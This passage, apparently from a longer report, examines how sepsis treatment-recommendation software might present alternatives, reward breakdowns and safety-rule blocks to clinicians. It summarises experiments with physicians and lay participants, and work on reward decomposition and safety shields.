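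Many of the alternatives, such as neighbouring doses of fluid, made clinical sense. But the system also treated the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. The researchers suggest this is because doctors give such doses only to patients so ill that the outcome is much the same either way. Those two options would still be an alarming pair to show a doctor. Sicker patients had fewer alternatives than healthier ones, although a second option might matter most for them. A critical care physician on the team helped interpret the results, but no clinician used the lists to make decisions.

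### The case against recommending anything

The system still produces the list of acceptable actions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that for some decisions the software should not pick an answer. He thinks a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that the usual explanation only justifies that option. People then follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and explanations have not reliably helped because many people do not engage with them.

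He proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. An evaluative panel for the septic woman would list her low blood pressure and high lactate beside A as reasons for more fluid, and her heart failure and the 3,000 ml she has already received as reasons against. It would do the same for B and C, without marking any option as best. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows users the evidence for and against different diagnoses in images of skin cancer.

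Miller bases the proposal on research on how experts tend to narrow a problem to a few likely options by intuition and then test each one. Good experts look for evidence both for and against an option. Miller also cites experiments in which some lay participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This made them slightly less likely to accept wrong advice, but it did not significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked it least of the designs they tried.

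Miller intends the proposal for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time to explore the options, which limits its use in intensive care. Treating septic shock is high-stakes, but the decision recurs every few hours, and clinicians have little time when a patient is deteriorating.

### 228 physicians and six difficult patients

In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues published a test of how the form of advice affects sepsis treatment, the largest described so far in this report. They used the model from their think-aloud study, which groups the 100 past patients most similar to the current one by the treatment they received and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The twelve possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). These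 death rates are simpler than action values because they require no assumption about later treatment. But like action values, they are unreliable when based on few patients, and 100 patients spread over twelve treatments average about eight per group.

The team first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. The team used off-policy evaluation to estimate that following the model would score 2.97 points more than the treatment clinicians had given (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

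The advantage disappeared in complicated cases. The model's policy was worth 1.43 points less than the clinicians' for the 40% of patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points less for patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems or groups of blood tests. Neither shortfall was statistically significant by itself, but the model did significantly worse in both groups than in other patients. Severe illness alone did not have this effect. A model can therefore look good on average and still give poor advice about the patients whose doctors most want help.

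The experiment used six such patients, all drawn from real records:

- a woman of 64 on a ventilator with pneumonia, a slow heartbeat and falling blood pressure despite noradrenaline;
- a woman of 53 with cirrhosis who had passed no urine after 1.6 litres of fluid in four hours;
- a man of 71 with heart failure and an infected gallbladder, on two vasopressors and needing more help from the ventilator after three litres of fluid;
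- a woman of 87 with worsening pneumonia who was breathing pure oxygen through a mask and receiving a diuretic;
- a previously healthy woman of 63 with a kidney infection, low blood pressure and possible fluid in her lungs;
- a man of 51 with advanced pancreatic cancer whose pressure was falling after three litres overnight.

The 228 American critical care physicians mostly worked in academic hospitals, and over 90% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each treated four to six of these patients on paper. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random: *Recommended Treatment*, which gave the one treatment with the lowest death rate; *Options to Consider*, which gave the two or three with the lowest; or *Options to Avoid*, which gave the one to three with the highest. Each physician treated one randomly chosen patient without AI advice, in place of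 a separate group without AI, so some unaided decisions came after the physician had seen advice on other patients.

Five intensive-care specialists had rated every treatment for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had one to four treatments with the highest rating, which for some patients was only 5. "Optimal" therefore means rated best by a small panel of experts, and nobody knows how the patients would have fared.

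| Advice | Physicians' optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The 31.8% shows how poor the recommendations were. In the main analysis, none of the three kinds of advice did significantly better than the 47.1% that physicians achieved unaided, which is the right baseline for judging whether the advice helped. Recommended Treatment came closest to a significant improvement (p = 0.077). Its only significant advantage was over Options to Avoid, with an odds ratio of 2.08. Its lead over Options to Consider could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

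The researchers had also preregistered a different main analysis, a comparison of the full 1-to-7 ratings, but later switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. On the planned analysis, Recommended Treatment only narrowly beat Options to Avoid (p = 0.049) and again did not significantly beat unaided physicians. It did significantly beat them in one supplementary analysis, which counted any "good enough" treatment and adjusted for the quality of the advice. Overall, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that one recommendation works better than a list of things to avoid, but only weak evidence that it works better than no advice.

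Physicians' responses to the advice help explain how they did so well with such weak recommendations. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and this increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, one step away on fluid or on vasopressors, and those neighbours were optimal much more often than treatments further away. The researchers think a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then adjust the plan. Seven physicians, five of them in the Recommended Treatment group, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case.

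Other explanations are possible. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and with six patients the result depends heavily on where the best treatments happened to lie relative to the bad advice. Physicians also had options that the model lacked, such as giving fluid first and starting a vasopressor only if that failed. For the woman with the kidney infection, the share of physicians choosing such a plan rose by 24 percentage points among those who saw the recommendation.

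Physicians did not make the same corrections when shown lists of options. When Options to Consider contained poor treatments, the share of physicians choosing one rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When Options to Avoid included a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of the physicians shown what to avoid, 23 said they would prefer to know what to do.

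This is discouraging for a set-valued policy, because its output would look much like Options to Consider. It is weaker evidence against Miller's view, because the physicians saw short lists of treatments chosen for their death rates, without the evidence for and against each one that he considers central. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing one recommendation first and letting the doctor open the alternatives.

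### Information alone, and longer lists

An earlier experiment came closer to testing information without a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 American clinicians to decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians decided some cases without an AI display, some with a display that gathered the important findings as a recorded voice reported them, and the rest with the same display plus a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

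Clinicians were right more often with information and a recommendation than with no display (odds ratio 1.80). Information alone was not significantly better than no display, nor significantly worse than information plus a recommendation.

The timing of the answers makes it hard to credit the recommendation with improving accuracy. Clinicians who settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% at the same stage in cases that showed information alone. The two displays were identical up to that point, so reading the recommendation can't explain the difference, which may be due to chance or easier cases. Of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one after it appeared in only 15, and in 103 they moved on to the next patient before seeing it.

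Results outside the clinic are more favourable to Miller. In general behavioural experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations, though they were slightly more likely to reject good advice. Clinicians treating patients bring far more knowledge to the task and have less time, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over.

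The number of options on a list can affect a decision. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 American primary care physicians a treatment plan for hip or back pain and suggested either one alternative or several. Physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one and in 62% when they saw two or more. Showing more than two made no further difference. An influential older study had instead found that a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan.

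The advice in this trial did not come from an AI, and the researchers designed the cases to have no single right answer, so neither 62% nor 44% is better. But the alternatives were all similar anti-inflammatory drugs, and the researchers suggest that listing several options of one kind may steer doctors towards that kind. A sepsis panel could do the same by accident. If the system divides fluid into fine steps and noradrenaline into coarse ones, three of the four rows may be for fluid, and a doctor could take that as support for giving it.

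## Breaking a recommendation's score into its parts

On the septic woman's panel, B (more noradrenaline) scores 0.03 higher than A (500 ml of fluid). Her doctor cannot tell from the totals alone whether B scores higher because more patients survive, because it keeps the blood pressure up or because it does less damage. A reward breakdown shows which channels account for the difference.

The invented system has three channels and does not discount later rewards:

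- **Survival:** 1 point if the patient leaves hospital alive, 0 if she dies.
- **Blood pressure:** up to 0.2 points, in proportion to the share of time her pressure stays in the target range.
- **Treatment harm:** a deduction for complications such as fluid in the lungs.

| Channel | A: 500 ml of fluid | B: more noradrenaline | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
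| Treatment harm | −0.17 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.03 |

The system predicts that 60% of patients like her survive after A and 58% after B. It also predicts that A keeps blood pressure in range 60% of the time and B 80%.

### Why the parts add up

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), worked out how to use such a breakdown to explain a system's choices. If the reward at every step is a sum of channels, the action value is a sum as well:

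Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected future reward from channel c alone. The channel values add up to the full action value because an action value is the average of a sum of rewards, and adding those rewards by channel gives the same total as adding them by step. This requires every Q_c to assume the same policy for all later treatments.

Some training methods break this condition. In the *hybrid reward architecture*, designed to speed up learning, each channel learns separately and assumes that later treatment will be the best for that channel. Suppose that in four hours the woman could have more fluid, worth 0.60 for survival and −0.20 for harm, or no treatment, worth 0.50 and −0.05. No treatment has the higher total, 0.45 against 0.40. The hybrid method instead adds the best value in each channel, 0.60 from the fluid and −0.05 from no treatment, to get 0.55, which is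 more than either option can give her.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the next action with the highest total and using that same action to update every channel. They proved that the channel values become correct if the software stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Hospital records cannot meet the last condition because doctors never give some treatments to certain patients.

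The researchers compared the methods in a small grid game where they could calculate the correct channel values. Their own method came very close to these values, and the hybrid method was far off. When the hybrid agent was one cell below a treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The breakdown showed that it did this because its "gold" channel predicted that gold would be collected later after any move that did not end the game, which made taking the treasure look like a loss.

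They also tested SARSA, which updates each channel using the action the agent actually takes next. During training, some of those actions are random, so the bars describe an agent that is still experimenting. With hospital records, SARSA would use the dose the doctor gave next, and the bars would describe B followed by ordinary care. That might suit a doctor who plans to take one suggestion and then use her own judgement, but the panel would have to show which later treatment the bars are based on.

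### The fewest reasons that decide it

Three bars are easy to compare, but some systems have many more channels, such as one with over ten that plays the video game Dota 2. For such cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The software totals the disadvantages, then adds up advantages, largest first, until their sum is greater.

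B's only disadvantage is survival, at 0.02. Its largest advantage, blood pressure at 0.04, outweighs this by itself, so the method leaves out the small gain on treatment harm. It also lists the disadvantages that make the chosen advantages necessary, here only survival. The panel could therefore print one line: "B leads on blood pressure, despite slightly lower survival."

Taken literally, that trade means two more deaths per hundred patients in return for better blood pressure readings, and her doctor would have good reason to refuse it. The doctor wants to raise the pressure mainly because low pressure damages organs and kills patients, and the survival channel already includes those deaths. A separate reward for blood pressure makes sense if it stands for something that survival misses, such as lasting kidney damage. It can also help a system learn when deaths are too few to give a clear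 signal. But the AI Clinician's developers deliberately left blood pressure out of its reward.

The survival loss is very uncertain. If the two survival figures were simple averages over the 96 and 104 past patients who received A and B, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.16 to +0.12, so the doctor can't conclude that A saves more lives. But there is also no evidence in the records that B improves survival, and B's lead depends on the designers' decision to reward blood pressure. This is another reason to treat the two as roughly equal.

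Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated moon lander. The agent earned 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. It also earned or lost smaller amounts for factors such as speed, angle and distance from the landing pad. Developers add these *shaping rewards* to give an agent frequent feedback while it learns. To the researchers' surprise, the shaping rewards determined nearly all of the agent's decisions, even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

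The agent still landed safely, because in that simulation a slow approach to the pad usually succeeds. In intensive care, a good blood pressure predicts a good outcome much less reliably.

### Experiments with lay participants

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at an American university, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game, choosing one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decisions. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw bars for six reward channels, maps of what had most influenced the agent, or both.

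At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.012). But in comparisons between individual groups, only those who had seen both bars and maps did significantly better than those who had seen no explanation.

The bars also revealed an error in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted heavy damage to friendly forts even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned its values with SARSA, which factored in the random attacks it made during training. Eight participants noticed the error, all of whom had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

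The accuracy of participants' predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three of the decisions, participants with both displays predicted least accurately and those with no explanation predicted most accurately. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, which is more than an intensive-care doctor usually has for a chart.

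*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which people recruited online tried to work out what different agents prioritised. After exclusions, 127 participants judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. Half the groups saw still images with reward bars, and the rest saw short videos without them.

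Participants with bars did significantly better in both games. One driving agent had earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants with bars identified its priorities correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on which scenes they saw, compared with 18% or 26% for those without. Participants with bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who had watched videos of the most important scenes.

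The task favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars show this almost directly. The researchers had also trained each channel separately, the method that produced misleading values in the grid game, so a participant could read the bars correctly and still be wrong about what the agent would do.

A doctor may also want to see what would happen under the other option. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with videos in which the driving agent took its second-best action and then carried on as usual for a few steps. In the first of two experiments, each of 115 lay participants saw one kind of display. They identified the agents' priorities correctly in:

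- 64% of comparisons with bars and alternative outcomes together;
- 45% with bars alone;
- 42% with alternative outcomes alone;
- 31% with ordinary videos.

The combination was significantly better than each of the others. A second experiment, in which 49 people each tried all three kinds of explanation, gave similar results (63%, 48% and 40%). But 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and one called it "too confusing". When the researchers used typical scenes instead of the most consequential ones, the combination kept its advantage only in scenes that revealed little about the agent.

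Nobody can rerun a septic patient's next day with the other treatment, so a panel would have to show a second model's forecast of her course under A and under B. That forecast could have errors of its own, and a film or graph might make it look more certain than it is.

Another experiment gives reason for caution about confidence. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents software that searches an agent's recent actions for changes that would have prevented a failure. Sixty lay participants studied ten simulated car crashes with explanations, then judged nine without explanations. During the study phase, all of them saw which earlier action to change, but only half also saw what to do instead.

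The fuller explanation made no significant difference to performance. Participants chose the right action in 42.6% of cases with it and 42.2% without it, and corrected the crash in 17.0% with it and 18.5% without it. Yet those who saw it rated it more useful and felt significantly more confident in their understanding. The experiment did not include reward bars or a group without any explanation, so we can't conclude from it whether reward bars help or whether either explanation is better than none.

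The four studies give reasonable evidence that reward bars help lay people recognise what an agent was trained to pursue, but none tested clinicians or asked participants to accept or reject advice. The nearest clinical evidence is the 2023 sepsis study, where clinicians saw action values that weren't broken into parts and rated the cases as harder than with no advice. A doctor would have an advantage over someone watching Pac-Man because she can judge whether a gain in blood pressure is worth a loss in survival. To benefit from the bars, though, she would have to look at them and make that judgement while a patient waited.

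### What the bars leave out

Even a correctly calculated breakdown shows what the designers chose to reward, which may differ from what is good for the patient. Noradrenaline, for example, can disturb the heart's rhythm. If the designers left that risk out of the treatment harm channel, B's bar would be the same length whether the risk was 1% or 20%, and nothing on the chart would show the omission. The panel could list what each channel counts, but the doctor would still have to notice what was missing.

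The designers also choose the size of each channel. With a maximum of 0.2 points for blood pressure, five extra percentage points of time in range count as much as one percentage point of survival. The patients' records don't determine that exchange rate. If the designers halved the maximum and the expected later treatment stayed the same, B's lead would shrink from 0.03 to 0.01. Blood pressure alone would then no longer outweigh the survival loss, and the minimal explanation would need to include treatment harm too. If the maximum fell below 0.05, A would score higher. The doctor would learn more about this recommendation from seeing the exchange rate beside the bars than from another decimal place.

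Any confounding in the records also carries over into the breakdown. The parts can be wrong even when the total is right. For example, if the system overestimates both survival and harm by 0.05, the errors cancel in the total, but two of the three bars are wrong.

Splitting a score into its parts makes some errors easier to see. In the lander simulation, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for channels that could only subtract points, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced these values to small errors early in training that the software had amplified. A hospital could check for this problem automatically, since the value for treatment harm should never be above zero. Other faults, such as a reward that consistently favours blood pressure over survival, are easier for an operator reviewing many patients to find than for a doctor treating one.

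The bars also don't explain the predictions behind them. A survival bar of 0.58 doesn't show whether the system took the woman's heart failure into account. The same problem arose in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, where one decision depended on how much attention the agent gave to its own health. Every participant who saw only the bars predicted that decision wrongly.

### Training scores for language-model agents

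Developers of clinical language-model agents now often train them on several scores at once, partly because a single score for the final answer can teach an agent to commit too early, as Murphy and Saenz found. These training scores usually can't be shown to the doctor as a reward breakdown because they aren't available when she needs them.

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, trained agents on the records of patients at a Californian hospital. The agent starts with a one-line summary, requests details from the record and has five turns in which to recommend a first treatment. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then acts as judge. It gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning from the evidence. The reward is

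(information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 × format error − 0.4 × no recommendation

where each of the last two terms is 1 if the fault occurred and 0 if it did not. An agent with scores of 3, 4 and 3 and no faults gets 10/15, or 0.67.

Across many patients, these scores can be very informative. On 142 test patients, the best version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.61, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.2 in the same task. The published averages allow a breakdown of that gap:

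| Channel | Trained Llama | GPT-5.2 | Contribution to Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (0–5) | 2.95 | 2.98 | −0.002 |
| Treatment (0–5) | 3.45 | 2.70 | +0.050 |
| Reasoning (0–5) | 2.79 | 3.02 | −0.015 |
| Made a recommendation in time | 98.8% | 83.1% | +0.063 |

The largest part of the lead comes from finishing within five turns, which alone outweighs both disadvantages. It may also explain some of the treatment gap, since a case without a recommendation presumably scores badly for treatment too. A hospital that saw only the overall scores, 0.61 and 0.51, might wrongly conclude that the smaller model led mainly because it made better oncology decisions.

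The same scores are unavailable while a doctor is still deciding how to treat a patient, because the judge needs a plan that does not exist yet. In the study, that plan is the one the patient's own oncologist wrote, which the researchers withhold from the agent. The scores also apply to the agent's whole attempt, so they cannot compare one treatment with another as the bars for A and B do.

The trained agent also contains no set of action values that software could split up. The training method generates eight attempts for each patient and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group, without learning to predict a treatment's score in advance.

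The treatment score also measures agreement with one doctor's decision, not the patient's outcome. Chen and colleagues asked four oncologists to work through 34 of the test cases under the same rules, and the oncologists averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for treatment. The sample is small, but Chen and colleagues also stress that several plans can be defensible for the same patient. A bar labelled "treatment: 2.9" could therefore represent good advice. GPT-5.2 extracted the reference plans from the notes, judged the results and was one of the models tested, so its errors or biases could affect all three.

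Some training rewards are not simply the sum of their parts. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained an agent to question simulated patients. After each turn, a language model scores the agent on eight criteria: safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, completeness, information gathering, agreement with an expert standard, empathy and clarity, and humility. The reward is normally a weighted sum of these scores. But if the safety score falls below a threshold, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores, and a failure on reasoning or accuracy makes it −0.75. At the end, the agent receives up to 1 point for matching the known correct diagnosis, which a doctor at the bedside does not have.

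Lai and colleagues chose this design because good scores elsewhere can offset a dangerous mistake in an ordinary sum. The invented sepsis system has that weakness, since it lets blood pressure offset lost survival. But with Lai and colleagues' design, eight separate bars would no longer add up to the total. Developers could restore the sum by giving the penalties their own bar and counting the other scores only when no penalty applied. The empathy bar would then mean "empathy in turns without a serious failure", which few doctors would guess from its label.

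A developer could still use a judge model to score each new recommendation without a reference plan. But the score would be a second model's assessment of the advice, and might have little to do with the agent's reasons for recommending it. In the sepsis system, by contrast, the bars add up to the score used to rank B first. Doctors would need to know which kind of score they were looking at, and somebody would have to check the judge model's assessments against those of specialists. Even the safety penalty in *Doctor-R1* only lowers a score during training and does not stop the finished agent from giving unsafe advice.

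## Showing the actions a safety rule has blocked

A penalty lowers an action's score, but a safety rule removes the action however well it scores. On the septic woman's panel, a rule has removed candidate D, a litre of fluid with noradrenaline unchanged. D has the highest score of the four candidates:

| Channel | B: more noradrenaline | D: 1,000 ml of fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.58 | 0.64 |
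| Blood pressure | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Treatment harm | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Under the rule, a patient with heart failure may receive no more than 50 ml of fluid per kilogram in 24 hours, which is 3,500 ml for a woman of 70 kg. Her chart shows that she has already received 3,000 ml. A would bring her exactly to the limit, and D would take her to 4,000 ml, so the rule blocks D. D scores only 0.02 higher than B, well within the uncertainty of such estimates, so blocking it may not make her worse off. But a doctor who sees only A, B and C can't know that the system gave its highest score to another action.

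### Four reasons an action is missing

A treatment can be absent from the list for reasons that have little to do with each other:

- A rule forbids it, as with D.
- A penalty lowered its score. If the designers had dropped the rule and counted treatment harm over a third more heavily, D would have scored below B. A panel with room for only the best option would then leave it out.
- The designers never made it available. The woman's system can't suggest raising her legs to test her circulation, or adding a second vasopressor.
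- The system never generated it. This applies to language-model agents, which write their own options instead of choosing from a fixed list.

Hospitals also remove options from their ordering software. The review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* calls this "restriction of choice" and reports that it led to fewer laboratory tests and lower spending. Those results don't show whether any patients went without a test they needed.

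The software records rules and penalties, so a panel can display their effects. A permanent note could list the treatments that the system cannot recommend because they are outside its range. If an agent never generated an option, the panel cannot display it, and the reviewer has to think of it herself.

### Masking

The simplest way to enforce a rule is a *mask*, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden for the patient's current state. The software works in four steps:

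1. It scores every candidate. Here D has 0.60, B 0.58, A 0.55 and C 0.47.
2. It checks the patient's data against each rule and marks the actions that would break one.
3. It deletes the marked actions or sets their scores to minus infinity.
4. It recommends the action with the highest remaining score, here B.

Developers need to apply the mask during training too. In the earlier Q-learning example, the best next action was worth 0.62 and raised B's value from 0.50 to 0.512. If a rule forbids that action and the best allowed one is worth 0.55, B's value should rise only to 0.505. Without the mask, B's value would include the benefit of later treatment that the system will never recommend. This matters for a limit on total fluid, because each dose reduces how much the rule will allow later. The state must also include the running total, or the software can't learn how a dose now restricts later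 ones.

Training also determines whether a blocked action has a meaningful score. If the developers discard every record in which a patient received a forbidden dose, D's score stays at its initial value of zero. A clinician who saw "0.00" beside D could then mistake it for a poor treatment, when the system had no training data on it.

The AI Clinician's exclusion of rarely used doses is a real restriction of this kind. Komorowski and colleagues describe it as a safety measure, but it still allows unusual advice. Clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but less often in the other 237.

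A reviewer could not tell from the recommendation alone that a rule had blocked an option. If doctors had rarely given a litre to patients like this woman, the system would remove D and recommend the best of the remaining options. The lack of data is no evidence that a litre is dangerous, but her doctor might assume that the software had compared it with the alternatives and found it worse. A panel should therefore distinguish "too little data" from "too risky".

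### Shields that look ahead

Some shields estimate what could happen several steps later. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that needs a model of how each action changes the situation, a definition of the harm to avoid, a number of steps h and a risk threshold ε (epsilon). For each action a in state s, it calculates

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

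Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The last term is the probability of harm in the remaining steps, assuming the safest available action at each one. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε.

Suppose the harm is fluid in the woman's lungs that puts her on a ventilator within 24 hours, and ε is 0.10. After a litre of fluid, her lungs have a 30% chance of becoming congested, which leaves a risk of 0.40, and a 70% chance of staying clear, which leaves a risk of 0.05. The risk of D is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, so the shield blocks it. If B has a 10% chance of congesting her lungs, its risk is 0.085, and the shield allows it.

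The 15.5% risk assumes that doctors take the safest action at every step after the litre, so the risk under ordinary care could be higher. D's score of 0.60 assumes that the system's own policy is followed instead. If the panel printed both numbers in one row, it would be combining figures for two different courses of treatment.

Rieder and colleagues sort states into four kinds. In "safe" states, every action is under the threshold. In "critical" states, only some actions are. In "dangerous" states, every action is over the threshold, but the harm has not yet happened. In "unsafe" states, the harm has happened. These words describe the available actions, so a doctor could easily misread "critical" as a description of the patient.

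In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. For a patient in deep shock, that might be the one least likely to congest her lungs, which could mean no treatment while her blood pressure falls. Her doctor would see three grey rows and a single recommendation when the doctor most needed alternatives.

The calculation is exact if the model is correct. A programmer can know the probabilities in a game, but developers would have to estimate those for septic patients from the same confounded records that produce the action values. Delayed observations are another problem. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle them, which would matter for a patient whose latest lactate result is six hours old.

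### One panel, three situations

The value of showing D depends on why the rule blocked it.

| Situation | What the doctor infers without D's entry | What she can infer with it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right, and another litre would congest her lungs | B is the best option, which is close enough | A litre scored well but is too risky for her |
| Somebody entered one litre twice, so she has really had 2,000 ml | B is the best option; nothing suggests an error | The recorded total looks too high and needs checking |
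| The rule doesn't suit her: a leg raise improves her circulation and a scan shows clear lungs | A litre must have scored worse than B | The limit takes no account of these findings, and a litre may be reasonable |

The entry gives the doctor a chance to tell apart the three situations, which would otherwise look identical on the screen. To do so, she has to read it and know enough about the patient to question it.

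Besides blocking D, the double entry may have distorted all four scores, because the fluid given so far is also part of the patient's state. Once somebody corrects the chart, the software should recalculate everything. If it only restored D to the list at 0.60, the doctor would see a score calculated as if the patient had received an extra litre.

Existing hospital software makes comparable mistakes. In two Saudi hospitals, old entries on patients' inactive medication lists triggered irrelevant warnings, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. A suicide-risk alert described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* relied on diagnoses in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. Clinicians see such warnings and can often dismiss them. But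 if a shield used the same data and the panel didn't show what it had blocked, it could remove a treatment without anyone noticing.

### What a useful entry contains

For the woman, the entry could read:

> **Blocked:** The rule blocked 1,000 ml of fluid over four hours.
> **Rule:** Patients with heart failure can receive no more than 50 ml/kg in 24 hours, which is 3,500 ml for this patient.
> **Data:** She has 3,000 ml recorded, and this dose would bring the total to 4,000 ml. Her problem list has an entry for heart failure from 2019. *Show fluid entries.*
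> **To lift:** A clinician can correct the record or call the senior intensive-care doctor on duty.

The shorter message "Blocked for safety" would give her doctor nothing to check. With the actual limit, the doctor can see how far D exceeds it, and with the list of fluid entries, she can find a duplicate. She can also see from the date of the diagnosis that it may be out of date, as with the heart valve disease that one patient in the 2026 study no longer had.

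Correcting a mistake and making an exception should be separate steps. If the doctor removes a litre that was recorded twice, the block should disappear without anyone's permission, because the total is no longer over the limit. If the total is right and the doctor still wants to exceed the limit, the hospital may reasonably require a second opinion.

The entry should also show what the block applies to. The invented system can only make recommendations. Its shield stops it from suggesting a litre, but the doctor can still order one herself. If the hospital's ordering software enforces the same limit, she faces a *hard stop*. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines this as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert.

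One hospital system required doctors to phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors overrode only 3% of the blocks by phoning, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone, according to *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*. A short delay before a repeat blood test is usually harmless, but when the patient is a woman whose blood pressure is 58, somebody needs to answer the phone at once.

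### The case against showing blocked actions

A long list of blocked actions would make the useful ones hard to find. A single fluid limit could block ten of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for the same reason. The panel could combine these into one line, but even that takes time to read, and the rule will presumably be right in most cases.

A more serious objection is that the entry might lead a doctor to give the dangerous treatment. D has the best score on the panel and the highest predicted survival, so a tired doctor could read the grey row as what the system would really recommend if a bureaucratic rule didn't block it. In the 2026 study of reasoning cues, fellows considered diuretics more often when they were mentioned on the screen.

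The opposite could happen if the rule is wrong. In the experiment with 228 physicians, fewer than half as many physicians chose a good treatment when it appeared on a list of options to avoid. A grey row could likewise discourage a doctor from giving the litre to a patient who needs it. However, that experiment used advice based on death rates, not rules, and no comparable experiment has tested how clinicians respond to actions blocked by a shield.

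A developer could hide the blocked action's score, which reduces the temptation but also hides whether the rule changed the recommendation. Alternatively, the panel could show a blocked action only if it would otherwise have ranked first or if the doctor starts to order it. On the woman's panel, D would appear under either condition, and lower-scoring blocked doses would stay hidden.

### Software that explains its blocks

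Rieder and colleagues' shield comes with three levels of explanation. In their driving example, a car is four metres behind an obstacle and the driver wants to know why it may not keep its speed. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, first shows that the distance makes the state critical. A second tree shows that only braking is safe at under five metres. If the driver asks for more, the software shows what would happen if the car kept its speed. After one step it would be two metres from the obstacle, and even braking would then end in a collision within two more steps.

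The method was tested on a grid with holes in the ice, a motorway simulation and an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. On a three-lane motorway where the car could change speed, the full shield was a table with 232,216 entries. One tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. With separate levels, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second averaged about 45.

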